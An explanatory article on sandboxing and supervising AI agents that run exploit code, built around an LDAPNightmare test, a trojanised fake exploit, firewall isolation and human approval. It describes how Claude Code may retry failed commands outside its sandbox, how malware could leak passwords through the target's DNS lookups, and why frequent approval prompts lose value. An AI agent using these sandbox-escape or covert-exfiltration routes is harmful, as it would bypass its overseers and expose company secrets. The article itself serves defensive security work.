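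That post accompanied an April 2026 update to OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that the toolkit can restore an agent's state in a new container if the old one is lost. This is useful for long tasks, but an operator shouldn't restore files saved after an exploit ran, because they could include malware.

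Both companies write mainly for programmers, and some of Claude Code's defaults work poorly for exploits. Its shell sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy designed for web requests and similar connections. Anthropic says programs that ignore the proxy can't connect even to an allowed address, and that UDP traffic, which is sent without first setting up a connection, can't leave the sandbox. Many exploits connect directly instead of using the proxy, so they would fail against a vulnerable server that the operator had allowed.

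When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the request goes to a person or a classifier, or an existing rule approves it automatically. If approved, the exploit code would run with the user's full access. Operators who use this sandbox for exploits should turn off these retries. They should also set Claude Code to stop if the sandbox can't start, because by default it continues without one.

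### An LDAPNightmare test that can reach only the target

Suppose an agent has to confirm CVE-2024-49113, the LDAPNightmare crash flaw, on a company's Windows server. The test machine is a new Windows virtual machine with no credentials or client files. The agent runs elsewhere, and a firewall outside the test machine allows traffic only between that machine and the server.

The genuine exploit can work under this rule. The target looks up the tester's domain through its own DNS server, so the test machine doesn't need DNS access. The tester does have to publish two DNS records for the domain before the test. As Yair and Morag describe, the target then contacts the test machine over UDP and gets the reply that crashes it. The firewall must therefore accept traffic that the target starts, not only connections that the test machine starts. Otherwise the exploit would fail and a vulnerable server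 would look safe.

In the original set-up, the target finds the test machine by broadcasting a query on the local network. Traffic between two machines on that network may never pass through the company's firewall, but the software that runs the virtual machine can enforce the firewall rule instead. According to Pentest-Tools.com's *Unpacking LDAPNightmare (CVE-2024-49113 and CVE-2024-49112)*, the DNS records can also point to a name that resolves to the test machine's address. The target then doesn't need to broadcast, so the operator can put the test machine on a separate network behind its own firewall.

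Now suppose the agent has downloaded the fake exploit instead. The steps below follow Trend Micro's analysis, *Information Stealer Masquerades as LDAPNightmare PoC Exploit*.

| What the malware tries to do | Result under the firewall rule |
|---|---|
| Write a PowerShell script to the temporary files folder and run it | Succeeds |
| Create a scheduled job that runs a second, encoded script | Succeeds |
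| Download a third script from Pastebin | Fails, because the test machine can't look up or contact Pastebin |
| Find the machine's public internet address and upload it | Never starts, because this code is in the Pastebin script |
| Collect system details and lists of files | Never starts, for the same reason |
| Upload the collected data to an FTP server | Never starts, and the firewall would block it anyway |

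The attacker gets nothing, even though nobody recognised the malware. If the next version included the collection code in the first program, it could gather data but not upload it, and the machine would hold little data to gather.

The scheduled job would still be there, however. If the operator later connected the machine to the internet, perhaps to install updates, the job might run again and complete the theft. Deleting the machine prevents this.

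Even if the test machine is isolated, the agent can wrongly report the server as safe, and the genuine exploit can crash a live server.

### The connection to the target

An agent can't confirm a vulnerability on a live machine without connecting to it, and malware on the test machine can use the same connection. A firewall can't reliably block the malware's traffic if it looks like the exploit's. In the LDAPNightmare test, the target may be a domain controller, one of the most valuable machines in the company. A trojanised exploit could carry a second attack that takes over the target and then uses the target's network access.

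Malware might not even need to take over the target to get data out, because the LDAPNightmare request makes the target look up any domain the sender chooses. Malware could put a stolen password into a name under the attacker's domain and ask the target to look it up. The lookup would carry the password to the attacker's DNS server, although the test machine had contacted only the target. Microsoft's update probably wouldn't prevent this, because the change that Yair and Morag describe checks a number in the LDAP reply and doesn't stop the lookup. The fake exploit did nothing like this. The method could carry only a little data at a time, but enough for a password.

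If the target is a website, malware could also post stolen data in a public comment there, where the attacker could read it later. Many sites use a content delivery network, which answers requests for many websites from shared addresses. If the firewall allows one of those addresses, malware may be able to reach the attacker's site through it. The target site's owner can avoid this by letting the agent test the site's own server directly.

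YesWeHack notes that testing an exploit against a realistic configuration often requires contacting systems on the internet, and that even tests from a sandbox may expose client data or information about vulnerable targets. The exploit needs the target's address, so malware on the test machine can read it too and may be able to detect whether the attack worked.

The operator can limit the risk by allowing only the ports the exploit needs, opening the connection just before the run and closing it straight afterwards. Each test machine should be able to reach only one target. Recording traffic at the firewall lets the owner check whether the test machine sent anything the exploit didn't need. If automated, these steps would add little time to each test, but working out which ports an unfamiliar exploit needs could take longer.

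None of this helps with an exploit that has to run on the target itself, such as one that turns an ordinary account into an administrator account. Unless the operator fully trusts the code, the only sensible place to run it is on a copy of the target.

### Testing a copy instead

The operator can put the test machine and a copy of the target on a network with no route to anything else. Malware can then attack only the copy, and a crash doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

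LDAPNightmare shows how closely the copy has to resemble the original. Yair and Morag first tried their attack between two servers in a lab, and it failed because the target's DNS server had no record of their test domain. After they bought a public domain, the target contacted their machine. On an isolated network, the operator would have to add a DNS server with the necessary records.

By doing so, the operator would also supply a condition that the live server may not meet. For owners who can't patch immediately, Microsoft recommends keeping domain controllers off the internet or blocking this kind of request from untrusted networks. An unpatched server with either restriction may be safe from an outside attacker, even though a copy without the restriction would crash. The test on the copy shows that the software is vulnerable, which is usually enough to decide whether to install a patch,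 but it doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw on the live server.

A clone of the live server is the most faithful copy, but it contains the same secrets. A cloned domain controller holds login data for the whole company, so a trojanised exploit that took it over could do serious harm if the isolation failed. A newly built server with invented accounts is safer, though it may lack a setting that determines whether the exploit works.

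Copying a device such as a router is much harder. In 93 of the 450 ReproBench runs, the agent found the right program in the device's built-in software but couldn't get it running on an ordinary computer. Only 11 of 150 combinations of model and vulnerability received full or nearly full marks from He and colleagues for this stage. Buying a second router would often be cheaper and more reliable than having an agent imitate one.

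Operators should normally test a copy of the live machine first. If the exploit works there, the agent can compare the live machine's updates and settings with the copy's. A live test is worth the risk only if the comparison leaves a doubt and resolving it would change what the owner does.

### When a person should approve the run

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, which casts doubt on the value of asking often. After the company added a sandbox, the number of requests fell by 84%. An agent on a disposable machine with no route to a live system can reasonably try commands without asking, since human review would add a lot of delay and catch very few problems.

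Some users prefer to step in only when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, but an infostealer in the exploit code could finish running before anyone could react.

Human approval is worth the delay before any action that deleting the test machine can't undo. The clearest cases are connecting to a live system and running an exploit that may crash it. A person should also approve any new address in the firewall rule and any login the agent brings onto the test machine. One request can cover the whole test of a target. It should give the CVE, the likely side effects, the exploit's result on a copy of the target and how long the connection will stay open.

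The AI Now Institute objects that people without security expertise wouldn't recognise signs of an attack like Friendly Fire, which is a good reason not to rely on approval to catch malware. But a server's owner doesn't need to recognise malware to decide whether the server can be offline that afternoon. OpenAI lets Codex users send approval requests to either a person or a reviewing agent, and for a live system the operator should choose the person.

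The delay in getting the owner's approval matters most just after a vulnerability becomes public, when attackers may already be using it. The agent can build a copy of the server and test the exploit on it while it waits, so approval may add little to the total time. Operators can also agree with the owner in advance on which servers the agent may test and at what hours. If nobody answers, the agent should report the live server as unconfirmed and include the result from the copy, which may be enough to persuade the owner to install the patch.
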